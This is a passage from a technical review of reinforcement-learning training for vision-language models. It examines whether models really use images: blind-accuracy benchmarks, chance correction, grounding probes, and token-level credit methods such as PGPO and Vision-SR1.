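On these numbers, the model trained with GRPO keeps 94% of its accuracy without the images, and the one trained with DAPO does slightly better without them than with them. Gao and colleagues conclude that training turned the models into blind reasoners. I find these figures hard to reconcile with other measurements. On Geometry3K, their GRPO model scored 40.2% with images and 37.8% with blank ones, while the normally trained model of the same size in Ye, Jiang and colleagues' experiment fell from 48.3% to 12.5%. The training data differed, and the prompts or question format may have differed too,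 but this is a very large disagreement on the same benchmark.

One of the paper's examples adds to the doubt. The question is about a chart of the sales of four items in two shops. Given a blank image, the model names all four items and gives the same eight sales figures as it does when given the real chart. Gao and colleagues treat this as hallucination, but the model is very unlikely to have guessed four names and eight numbers by chance. It may have memorised the test question, or it may have received the image after all. Gemini 3 Pro shortened the responses for publication, so it could also have introduced the figures. Memorisation would be consistent with high blind scores, but it would make them a poor guide to how the model treats an unfamiliar image.

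### Why benchmarks disagree

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from guessing. A model that gets 40% of four-option questions right with images and 25% without them has kept 63% of its accuracy, but 25% is what pure chance would give. Ye, Jiang and colleagues therefore measure chance-corrected blind retention,

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

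where $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies with and without the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 1 means that removing the images costs nothing, and 0 means that it reduces the model to chance. These are some of their figures for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | With image | Without | Chance | Plain ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
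| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MathVista, free answers | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK and MathVerse look equally easy to answer without the image when compared by the plain ratio. After the correction, the image matters much more on BLINK than on MathVerse, although the BLINK estimate is rough (the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45). The result can depend heavily on the choice of $c$. Retention on HallusionBench is 0.79 if the answers are treated as free text and −0.26 if they are treated as a choice between yes and no.

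The same caution applies to *MIRAGE* (2026), which reports that, without images, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, with medical benchmarks among the highest. These percentages are not adjusted for chance. A model with 75% accuracy on four-option questions would keep a third of it by guessing at random.

Some questions can be answered from the text alone without guessing. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. It attributes them to wording or options that give the answer away, and to questions that only require general knowledge. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, describes another kind of question, where the text already states most of what the solver needs and the picture only illustrates it. Answering such a question without the image is ordinary reasoning rather than cheating.

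Questions in other benchmarks are hard to answer without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest version of the questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6-astra passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three blind attempts but only 4 on all three, roughly what guessing on questions with two options would produce. A small drop can also mean that the model fails either way. On one task in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, three models scored 0% both with and without images.

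Training collections differ in the same way, and this affects what a model can learn from blind training. Ye, Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment on ViRL39K, testing each model under the condition it had trained in. The model trained on real images gained 20.4 points, and the one trained on gray canvases gained 14.9. In the equivalent test on Geometry3K, the gray-canvas model gained only 1.4. So on ViRL39K a model can learn to answer many questions from the text alone, whether by shortcuts or because the text contains the necessary facts. The mathematics runs in *SeePhys Pro* used a subset of ViRL39K, filtered to questions that GPT-5-mini judged to need their images. The Geometry3K evidence against shortcuts may not apply to those runs.

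### Right images, blank images and wrong images

A model that answers medical questions from their wording rather than the image could do harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL: the original, one that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on medical text, and one they had trained on medical images with questions. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks with the real image, a gray image, and an image from another question in the same benchmark.

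The clearest result is on PMC-VQA, whose questions are also the source of the image-trained model's training data.

| PMC-VQA | Real image | Gray image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| Trained on medical text | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| Trained on medical images | 57% | 48% | 44% |

Training on images raised accuracy by 7 points with the right picture and by 19 points with a blank or wrong one, so most of what the model learned evidently did not depend on the picture. On Geometry3K, by contrast, the gains disappeared without the diagrams.

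The other findings are less certain. On PathVQA, the text-trained model did better with wrong images (65%) than with right ones (56%), but the interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of wrong images to 5 points in favour of right ones. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, both trained models scored 63%. With gray images, the text-trained model still scored 51% and the image-trained model 44%. The two models learned from different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training without images.

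Zafar and colleagues also counted how often the answer changed when they swapped in a wrong image. Over all four benchmarks, this happened 48.2% of the time for the original model and 39.8% for the image-trained one. They treat the image-trained model's other 60.2% of answers as independent of the image, which is too strong because two different scans can both call for the answer "yes". Conversely, an unsure model may change its answer arbitrarily. In one example, the question is whether a liver is normal, and the wrong image is a chest X-ray. The image-trained model answers that such an X-ray can't settle the question. The text-trained model gives the same caveat but then answers that the liver is normal.

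### Longer training and the loss of grounding

Accuracy on a benchmark can also hide a decline in what the model can read. To measure this, Ye, Jiang and colleagues made 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Each pair has one question, which names a point and asks for one of its coordinates, and the answer differs between the two plots. The model has to get both right, so a model that gives the same answer for both scores zero. This tests grounding, because the model has to find the named point and base its answer on the point's position.

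After the 100-step runs on Geometry3K, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on this test had barely changed. It rose 1.8 points with real training images and fell 2.8 with gray ones. The model improved more at reading a value when an arrow marked the point, gaining 14.3 points with real images and 13.8 with gray ones. The same model was then trained for 400 steps in two separate runs, both with real images.

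| Steps | Geometry3K accuracy, two runs | Grounding, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

Between steps 100 and 400, grounding fell by 7.0 and 5.2 points, to below where it started, while accuracy on Geometry3K ended slightly higher. Comparing only the benchmark scores at those two steps would therefore miss the drop in grounding. Accuracy peaked at step 200 and then fell, so the later losses affected accuracy as well as grounding. Although the score in the first run was nearly flat, 137 of the 601 answers changed between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers.

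The cause is unclear because these runs trained for longer, updated the vision encoder, used an unfiltered set of problems and added a reward for format. Without a blind run of the same length, we can't tell whether the images contributed.

In the shorter runs, three models trained on gray canvases each failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. On 39 of the 40 individual plots that all three got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. The most common error was to answer 1 when the coordinate was −1. On 29 of those 39 plots, at least one model trained with real images made the same mistake, so the training images can't be the cause.

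In the 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, grounding improved by 3.5 points (interval 1.3 to 5.8) after 100 steps with real images, while the change after gray canvases was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet gray canvases had recovered 78% of this model's benchmark gain. Training on real images improved its ability to find a point in a plot, but that improvement was barely visible in the Geometry3K score.

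## Which abilities does the training improve?

When a model gets better at finding a point in a plot, its vision encoder may have improved, its language model may be making better use of what the encoder already supplied, or the model may be using reasoning to reach a more plausible reading. Total scores can't separate these possibilities, so several studies examine the model's internals or test it on the same problem in different forms.

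### Better features or better use of them

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO to act in four environments. The model had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, make 12 from two cards, push boxes onto targets (the puzzle Sokoban) and find objects in a simulated home. The reward came mainly from completing the task. Success rose from 15.6% to 78.1% on the lake and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

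The researchers also asked simple questions about single screenshots, such as how many holes the lake had. The model never trained on these questions, but its accuracy on them rose by up to about 11 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, brought no such improvement, even though the demonstrations came from the same environments.

Zhang and colleagues used probes, as in the coloured-block task, to find out where the improvement arose. They trained small networks to predict the answer, such as the number of holes or boxes, from the vectors at three places in the model, and repeated this at 11 checkpoints.

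| Where the probe reads | Frozen lake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 65.6–68.9%, no trend | 20.7–23.6%, no trend |
| Middle of the language model | 80.6% → 91.7% | 47.9% → 63.6% |
| Last layer of the language model | 80.6% → 85.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information in a form that a small network can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses it. Before training, the model itself answered 29% of the questions about holes correctly, while the probe on its last layer reached 81%. (The probe had the advantage of 720 labelled examples of this one question.)

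An unsuccessful probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain at least as much information about the image as any later layer. Yet even before training, the probes did worse at the encoder than in the language model, so they must have missed some of that information. The flat line therefore shows only that the number of holes became no easier to extract from the encoder's output. The encoder could still have changed in ways that helped the later layers, and Zhang and colleagues accept that its features may have drifted, so "not how to perceive" is too strong a summary of this evidence.

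They also measured attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on other tokens, using weights that add up to one. They divided the average weight on an image token by the average weight over all tokens. During training, this ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while the same ratio for text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660.

These shifts are tiny, so the researchers tested whether attention mattered by changing it directly. In the untrained model, they added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of all image tokens in the later half of the layers, which multiplies each image token's weight relative to text by $e^{\lambda}$. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the lake questions (nine more right answers out of 180) and from 25.0% to 27.9% on the Sokoban questions (four more out of 140). The gains in the other two environments were below two percentage points. Adding the constant to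 text tokens instead lowered accuracy on the lake questions to 23.3%.

More attention to the image can therefore help, but it probably explains little of what reinforcement learning achieved. In another version, training the constant on labelled questions raised the attention measure in Sokoban from 0.411 to 0.632, about twelve times the 0.018 rise reported for reinforcement learning. A shift that small is unlikely to produce an 11-point gain by itself, unless it falls on exactly the right image tokens. The rest of the gain probably comes from other changes in how the model processes the image.

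### Does the reward reach the encoder?

In many training runs, reinforcement learning can't improve the vision encoder because the developers freeze it. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) lists seven public codebases for reinforcement learning on these models, of which four update the encoder and three freeze it. A frozen encoder produces the same features for an image before and after training, so any improvement in reading the image has to come from the parts of the model that process those features.

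When the encoder is trainable, the reward seems to affect it. Song and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL for 1,500 steps with GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, using a codebase designed for drawing boxes around objects. They then detached the encoders and tested them without the language model. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects, the GRPO encoder scored 53.9% and the supervised fine-tuning encoder scored 52.0%. On segmentation, which means assigning each part of an image to an object or surface, they scored 35.5% and 33.7%.

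This result may not contradict the flat probes, because the two studies made different comparisons. Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning but not with the untrained encoder, so reinforcement learning may have improved the encoder, or supervised fine-tuning may have damaged it. The tasks also differ. A reward for placing a box correctly depends directly on where things are in the image, while an agent can fail for many reasons unrelated to vision. Their training run was also ten times as long as the one on the frozen lake. Testing the same encoder before and after each kind of training would resolve most of this uncertainty.

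For assigning credit to steps, better use of unchanged features should count as better perception. If a model writes "30" more often when the bar is 30 high, its perception step has improved, whichever parameters changed. But the distinction between better features and better use of them matters for how far training can go, because the language model cannot learn to recover a detail that a frozen encoder has discarded, whatever the reward. Training may still be far from that limit, because the probe on the coloured-block task recovered far more from the features than the model did.

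### The same problem as text and as a diagram

MathLens, the benchmark in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, uses a model's answers to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. Each of its 926 geometry problems is built from a list of facts, such as the size of an angle, and presents them as a diagram, a complete text description and about seven short questions with two options each. A wrong answer to a short question counts as a perception error, and failure on the text version counts as a reasoning error. If a model passes both tests but fails on the diagram, the failure goes into a third category for leftover errors.

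The table shows the effect of the reinforcement learning stage alone in four released models.

| Model | Training just before | Text version | Diagram version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker-7B | none added | 38.9% → 41.1% | 33.2% → 35.7% |
| Vision-R1-7B | examples with images | 35.2% → 48.6% | 26.8% → 36.0% |
| Revisual-R1-7B | text-only examples | 62.3% → 63.8% | 39.2% → 45.8% |
| OVR-7B | text-only examples | 66.2% → 70.4% | 38.7% → 43.7% |

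The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception, especially in models that already reason well in text. Revisual-R1 fits this pattern, but OVR fits it only weakly, and Vision-R1 gained more on the text version, which has no diagram. As the researchers point out, these models also differ in their data and settings, so the order of the training stages may not have caused the differences in gains.

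The short questions give more direct evidence. Every model trained with reinforcement learning improved on them overall, but the gains were uneven. VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 81.7% on identifying points on the same circle and from 49.0% to 60.6% on identifying parallel lines. Its accuracy on identifying sides of equal length fell from 57.4% to 50.0%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that models learn cues drawn at the element itself more easily than marks they have to match across two separate sides. Accuracy on labelled lengths barely changed, but it was already 87%.

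Text-only training also improved the perception scores. Before any reinforcement learning, training on examples without images raised Revisual-R1's accuracy on angle sizes from 68.1% to 82.3%. This training sends no gradient to the vision encoder, so the model must have made better use of the same visual features. The answers that became correct contained more phrases such as "Wait", which suggests that the model was checking and revising its first reading. Such perception scores therefore partly measure reasoning.

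The remaining errors made up a growing share of the total as the other kinds declined. This could mean that models struggle to combine seeing with reasoning, but some of these errors are probably ordinary misreadings, because a model that can't read a fact can still guess the right answer to a two-option question half the time.

### Studies that find no gain in perception

Xiao and colleagues concluded instead, from 50 MathVista problems, that a reward for the final answer does not improve perception. Their significance test counts only the problems where the model's reading changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. There were only six such problems for Qwen2-VL ($p=0.22$) and six for Qwen2.5-VL ($p=0.69$). For either model, all six would have had to change in the same direction to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The test could therefore easily have missed a real gain like the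 one MathLens found with over 6,000 short questions.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared three families of models before and after reinforcement learning, with mixed results. Its vision score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one. The score fell from 47 to 42 in one family and from 40 to 35 in another, and rose from 44 to 50 in the third. A model can lose points without seeing any worse if it learns to answer more questions without the image, and blind gains show that this is a real possibility.

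A second score, for questions that the model gets right both from the image and from a description of it, rose by 3 to 8 points in all three families. Attention from the reasoning to the image also increased in the middle and later layers, in line with the agent experiments. When Li, Li and Zhou froze the last third of the language layers as a control, the reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, the same as in normal training, and the second score rose from 21 to 27 instead of 29. This result doesn't support their argument that training has to change the later layers to produce its gains.

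Some declines may be real. Ye and colleagues found a loss of grounding in longer runs of their plot experiments. They also cite a case in which reinforcement learning on reasoning alone raised the mathematics scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL but lowered its segmentation score. Segmentation was not part of that training, so the reward did not penalize losing the skill.

### When the question repeats the diagram

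The wording of the training questions can determine which ability improves. In *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL with DAPO on geometry problems whose diagrams show all the necessary facts. The text repeated those facts in one run, while in the other the researchers deleted from the text whatever the diagram showed. They tested each model on both versions.

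| Model and training | Full text | Facts only in the diagram | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 24.0% | 18.1% | 5.9 |
| 3B, trained on full text | 62.1% | 44.8% | 17.3 |
| 3B, trained on reduced text | 51.2% | 50.5% | 0.7 |
| 7B, untrained | 37.8% | 30.0% | 7.8 |
| 7B, trained on full text | 74.2% | 53.8% | 20.5 |
| 7B, trained on reduced text | 63.4% | 60.4% | 3.0 |

Training on full text widened the gap between text and diagram accuracy, but it also more than doubled the small model's accuracy when the facts were only in the diagram. That accuracy fell only from 76% to 72% of the text score. The gap therefore widened mostly because the model improved faster on text, as in the physics experiment with words and pictures.

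The comparison between the two training runs is more informative. Deleting the repeated facts raised scores by about six points on the diagram version and lowered them by about eleven on the text version. Both runs used the same images and algorithm, and every token in a response still shared one advantage, but the reward depended more on reading the diagram when the repeated facts were deleted. In the two-stage model, a complete text raises $g$, the chance of a right answer without a correct reading, and so lowers the benefit of reading correctly.

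Training on a mixture of both kinds of question can avoid the trade-off. It brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 70.1% on full text and 65.7% on the diagram version, a better average than either run in the table. But the skill transferred poorly to the image-heavy questions of MathVerse, whose diagrams often lack such explicit markings. The same model gained only 2.6 points there, compared with 35.7 on the diagrams it had trained on. Yao and colleagues used a single training collection, so the effects may differ in size with other data.

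### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can also read an image correctly and then lose the right answer while it reasons. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested for this in three models already trained for visual reasoning. They interrupted each response at commas, full stops and line breaks and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy rose with the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

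GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, as perception errors, 33% as logic errors and the rest as missing or wrong knowledge. According to Tian and colleagues, the model had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point in 32% of the perception errors. In their introduction they describe this share as a majority, which would fit if the 32% were a share of all errors, not just perception errors. They rightly call the measure loose, because a model that guessed independently among four options at five stopping points would be right at least once 76% of the time. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because it also counts the answers that further reasoning corrected.

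Their explanation is "visual forgetting", in which the model relies less and less on the image as the response grows. They support it with an example in which the share of attention on the image shrinks almost to nothing. Some of that shrinkage would occur even if the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, because a longer response adds more of them. With 1,024 visual tokens and a 100-token question, the image's share would fall from 91% to 63% after the model had written 500 tokens. This decline within one response is also compatible with the rise that other studies found when they compared whole models before and after training.

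A more direct test was to insert the image again at four points in the reasoning. This raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, and Vision-R1's score on HallusionBench rose from 49.5% to 51.8%. Reminding the model in words to look at the image helped less. Losing track of the image therefore seems to cause some errors, but the gain was modest, so others may have different causes, such as a mistaken inference that overrides a correct reading of the image.

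These late failures cause the same problem for GRPO as the addition error in the chart example. The negative advantage falls on a correct reading of the image, and here it also falls on a right answer reached halfway through.

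## Can a text-only reference show what the image contributed?

To credit a correct reading of an image separately, a training method has to compare it with something, such as what the same model would write without the image. If the model would have written the same words, the image presumably contributed little to them. A text-only reference is any second pass, or second set of responses, that provides this comparison.

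"Text-only reference branch" describes a function, and no published system seems to use the name for one of its own parts. The closest wording is the "reference branch" in *VAttnPO* (2026), which runs the model on the known correct answer and records which parts of the image it attends to. Because that branch keeps the image, it can guide where the model should look but can't show what the model would do without the image. The underlying assumption also appears outside training, in contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's predictions while it answers. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) explains the idea that subtracting a prediction made from a degraded image should cancel whatever the model expected from the text alone.

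Researchers remove the image in three quite different ways:

- **Re-scoring.** The model keeps the response it wrote with the image, and a second pass computes how likely each token would have been without it.
- **Blind answering.** The model writes new answers from the question alone.
- **Answering from a description.** The model describes the image in words, then answers again from the question and its own description.

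### Re-scoring a response without its image

Perception-grounded policy optimization (PGPO), the method that Ye, Li and colleagues propose in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, is a clear case of re-scoring. For each token, it measures visual dependency as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image:

$$S_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid I, s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid I, s_t)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)},$$

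where $I$ is the image, $s_t$ is the question plus the tokens so far, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the next token must be one of two digits. With the image, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and without it 0.1 and 0.9. The visual dependency is then

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), so a method that compared only the model's uncertainty would find no change, even though the image reversed the prediction. Ye, Li and colleagues chose KL divergence partly for this reason.

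Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so in practice they estimate the sum from the one token that the model wrote. If $r$ is that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it, the estimate is $r - 1 - \ln r$. In the example, it is 1.31 for the digit that the image makes more likely and 5.80 for the other one. Weighted by how often the model writes each digit, the average is again 1.76. But training uses the individual estimates, so the digit that the image makes less likely scores more than four times as high as the other. If the image is clear, that digit is the misreading, and it counts as more "visual" than the correct reading.

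The second pass hides the visual tokens from the text but keeps them in the sequence, because deleting them would shift the position of every later token. It processes the whole response in parallel and adds only 10.6% to training time.

As a check, Ye, Li and colleagues scored the tokens in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's responses to MathVerse problems that rely on their diagrams. Most tokens scored low. Numbers and geometric terms scored higher on average than function words, as did words that GPT-5 marked as impossible to infer without the image. In captions of 5,000 photographs, objects that were present scored higher than objects the model had invented. The score evidently tracks something visual, but these average differences don't show how often it misjudges individual tokens.

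### Later words look textual

The text-only pass still includes everything the model has already written, which reveals much of what it read from the image. In the response "The left bar is 30 and the right bar is 45, so the total is 75," the model gives "30" a low probability without the image, so that token scores high. By "75", both heights are in the text, so the model can predict the sum without the image. The score at "75" is therefore close to zero, although the total depends entirely on the image.

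This partly helps separate seeing from reasoning, since "75" is a calculation and "30" is a reading. The scores effectively count each visual fact once, where it first appears, but they don't measure how much the image contributed to the answer. They also miss second looks at the image. If the model rechecks the height in the chart and writes "30" again, the repeated number scores almost nothing because the earlier text already predicts it. Even a passing phrase such as "the shorter bar on the left" lowers the score of the number that follows.

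*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which studies models that take audio as well as images, shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers considered rewarding responses when swapping the relevant image or recording would reverse the model's preference between answers. They didn't train with this reward because a check beforehand showed that it would be zero for every response. Once the model had written its response, its preference depended far more on that text than on the image or sound.

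### A blind model does not average over images

In their appendix, Ye, Li and colleagues interpret the score as the information that the image provides about the next token. This is correct only if the text-only prediction is an average over all the images that could have accompanied the text, weighted by how likely each one is. They call the prediction "visually-marginalized", which means that it is such an average. But hiding the visual tokens doesn't make the network compute one. The network receives a question about a figure and a half-written answer that describes the figure, without the figure itself, and such input may have been rare in its training.

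The size of the error has a simple form. Let $m$ be the true average prediction and $\pi_\varnothing$ what the blind model actually predicts. Then, averaged over images,

$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_I \,\|\, \pi_\varnothing)\big] = \mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_I \,\|\, m)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \pi_\varnothing).$$

The first term on the right is the information from the image. The second is the blind model's error, which is never negative, so the score overstates the information on average.

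The distortion can go either way for a single token. Suppose a bar is equally likely to have any of ten heights and the model always reads it correctly. Each reading then carries $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats of information. Now suppose the blind model gives "20" a probability of 91% and each of the other nine heights 1%. A correct reading of 20 scores 0.09, and a correct reading of any other height scores 4.61. The scores differ by a factor of almost fifty, even though the model reads every height equally well.

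The method of removing the image also matters. In the Geometry3K experiments by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, the untrained model did slightly better with a gray canvas than with no image. To stay closer to normal inputs, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, replace the most relevant image features with the average image feature, because random noise would disturb the features' usual statistics. One could also train the model to predict responses with the image hidden, since the best prediction is then the average over images.

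Gao and colleagues observed that models without images invent chart values. This is weak evidence of such habits, because a model that averaged perfectly over images would also write a specific number when it had to pick one.

### From scores to credit

PGPO turns the scores into weights on the advantage. It first takes $\log(1+S_t)$, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate, and rescales the results within each response to run from 0 to 1. Calling the rescaled score $d_t$, the weight is

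$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} d_t/\tau & \text{if } d_t < \tau,\\[2pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{d_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } d_t \ge \tau,\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.4 and a boost $\beta$ of 2. Finally it rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response, and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight.

Suppose a response has ten tokens, one with $d=1$, one with $d=0.7$ and eight with $d=0.1$. Their weights start at 3, 2 and 0.25, and become 4.29, 2.86 and 0.36 after the last step. No weight is negative, so every token keeps the sign of its response's advantage. In response C of the chart example, the model read the bars correctly but added them wrongly. The score measures how much a token depends on the image, not whether it is correct, so PGPO would penalize the correct reading more than GRPO does.

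Ye, Li and colleagues argue that the weights make the updates less noisy. They split the tokens into visual and background ones, assume that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, and show that shrinking the background weights to a small $\varepsilon$ multiplies the background tokens' contribution to the noise by $\varepsilon^2$. This is correct for the background tokens, but the proof also assumes that the visual tokens keep weights of around 1, which the last rescaling step rules out. If a tenth of the tokens are visual and the rest have weights near zero, the visual tokens' weights must average almost 10 for the overall average to be 1.

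This can reverse the conclusion because noise grows with the square of the weights, and numbers that average 1 have squares that average at least 1. If all tokens had equally large gradients, any uneven weighting would add noise, and the ten-token example would have about 2.8 times as much as plain GRPO. PGPO reduces total noise only if the background tokens have much larger gradients than the visual ones. That may be true, since gradients tend to be larger where the model is unsure of its next word, but the proof doesn't establish it.

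The proof also assumes that the advantage is independent of the gradients. If this were exactly true, the average update would be zero and the model would learn nothing, with or without the weights. At best, the assumption is a rough approximation for estimating noise.

### How much PGPO gained

Ye, Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on ViRL39K. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MathVerse, and counted the vision-centred part of MathVerse again as an eighth.

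| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| GRPO | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| DAPO | 43.8% | 52.7% |
| PAPO | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| VPPO | 45.3% | 54.1% |
| PGPO | 46.0% | 54.7% |

PAPO and VPPO are rival methods that compare the normal image with a damaged one. The 18.7% average improvement reported in PGPO's abstract is relative to the untrained model, and GRPO alone achieves most of it. PGPO scores about two points higher than DAPO, whose recipe it builds on. DAPO gained only 0.1 points when it ran for as long as PGPO, so extra computing time doesn't explain the difference.

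PGPO leads VPPO by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Three identical runs in Jin and colleagues' experiment on entropy differed by up to 0.4 points, so repeated runs are needed to confirm a lead of this size. PGPO's gain over DAPO may come partly from more stable training. The 7-billion-parameter DAPO run collapsed near the end, while PGPO kept improving, and the table uses DAPO's best checkpoint from before the collapse.

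It's less clear that the gain comes from better perception. PGPO beat DAPO by 3.3 points with the small model and 3.5 with the large one on MathVerse as a whole, but by only 2.4 and 2.0 on the vision-centred part, where better perception should matter most. On MMStar, where models without the image do no better than chance, the small model gained 0.7 points.

The results also depend on the settings. Over six combinations of threshold and boost, the small model's MathVerse score ranged from 56.1% to 62.1%, and two of the six fell below DAPO's 58.8%. Only suppressing low-scoring tokens worked better than only boosting high-scoring ones (60.3% against 59.0%), and Ye, Li and colleagues conclude that suppression matters more. But because the weights must average 1, suppressing some tokens boosts the others. In the boost-only version, no token can have more than three times the weight of another,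 while the suppression-only version has no such limit. Suppression may therefore have scored higher just because it allows larger differences in weight. The ablation also doesn't include a run with the same weights shuffled randomly among the tokens, which would show whether targeting visual words matters.

### Answering the question blind

A model can also answer the question afresh without the image. Suppose it succeeds at a rate of $b$. It seems natural to subtract $b$ from the reward, so that the model earns only what the image added. In GRPO this has no effect whatever. Every response in the group answers the same question and loses the same $b$, so the group's average falls by $b$ as well:

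$$(r_i - b) - \mathrm{mean}(r_1 - b,\dots,r_G - b) = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

The standard deviation and every advantage also stay the same. In the chart example, subtracting a blind success rate of 0.25 changes the rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 1 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, but the advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1.

Other ways of using $b$ inside the reward fail for similar reasons. Multiplying all the rewards by $1-b$ changes nothing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Giving every correct response the same bonus does not help either, because the rewards still take only two values, and the normalisation turns any two values into the same pair of advantages. *VisExMEM* (2026), which trains a model to judge claims about images, puts its measure of image dependence into a separate term of the training objective because a signal shared by all responses to one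 input "is largely removed by within-group centering".

Switching from GRPO to another policy-gradient method wouldn't help much. In any such method, shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the question doesn't change the average update, because the shift's effects on the possible responses cancel when weighted by how often each occurs. The appendix on PGPO proves this and shows that a large enough shift adds noise that grows with the square of its size.

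The blind success rate, measured without the image, can still help to choose questions, or to weight them if the weight is applied after normalisation. *Truth in the Few* (2025) selects training questions partly by how much the model's output changes when the image is missing, because a model that gives nearly the same output either way may not be using the image. Blind success rates can similarly be used to audit training data.

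Such a comparison measures how much the image helps on a whole question, not at each token, and even for a whole question it doesn't separate perception from reasoning. In the two-stage model, the image raises the success rate by $pq(1-g)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the chances of reading and reasoning correctly and $g$ is the chance of a lucky answer. With no lucky answers, an increase of 40 percentage points could come from a model that reads correctly half the time and reasons correctly 80% of the time, or the other way round.

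### Answering from the model's own description

A signal that differs between responses to the same question survives the normalisation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, get one by asking the model to write a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer. The description should contain everything needed to solve the problem. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and the description, and earns a "visual reward" of 1 if it reaches the right answer. (Both passes also earn a small reward for following the format.)

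The chart example shows the appeal of this. Suppose the second pass always adds correctly.

| Response | Description | Reward for the original answer | Reward for the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 and 45, right | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 and 45, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 and 45, right | 0 | 1 |
| D | 20 and 45, wrong | 1 | 0 |

The original rewards cancel out for each reading, while the second-pass rewards perfectly separate the correct readings from the misreadings. If training applied the second-pass rewards to the words of the description, "30" would get +1 in both A and C.

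Real second passes make mistakes too. In the two-stage model, a correct description raises the chance of success in the second pass by $q(1-g)$, just as a correct reading does in the first. The second pass helps because the model reasons again from scratch, so the slip in response C no longer counts against the reading. It may also lower $g$, since the model can't make up for a bad description by looking at the image again. Running several second passes would test each description more reliably, but Vision-SR1 uses one.

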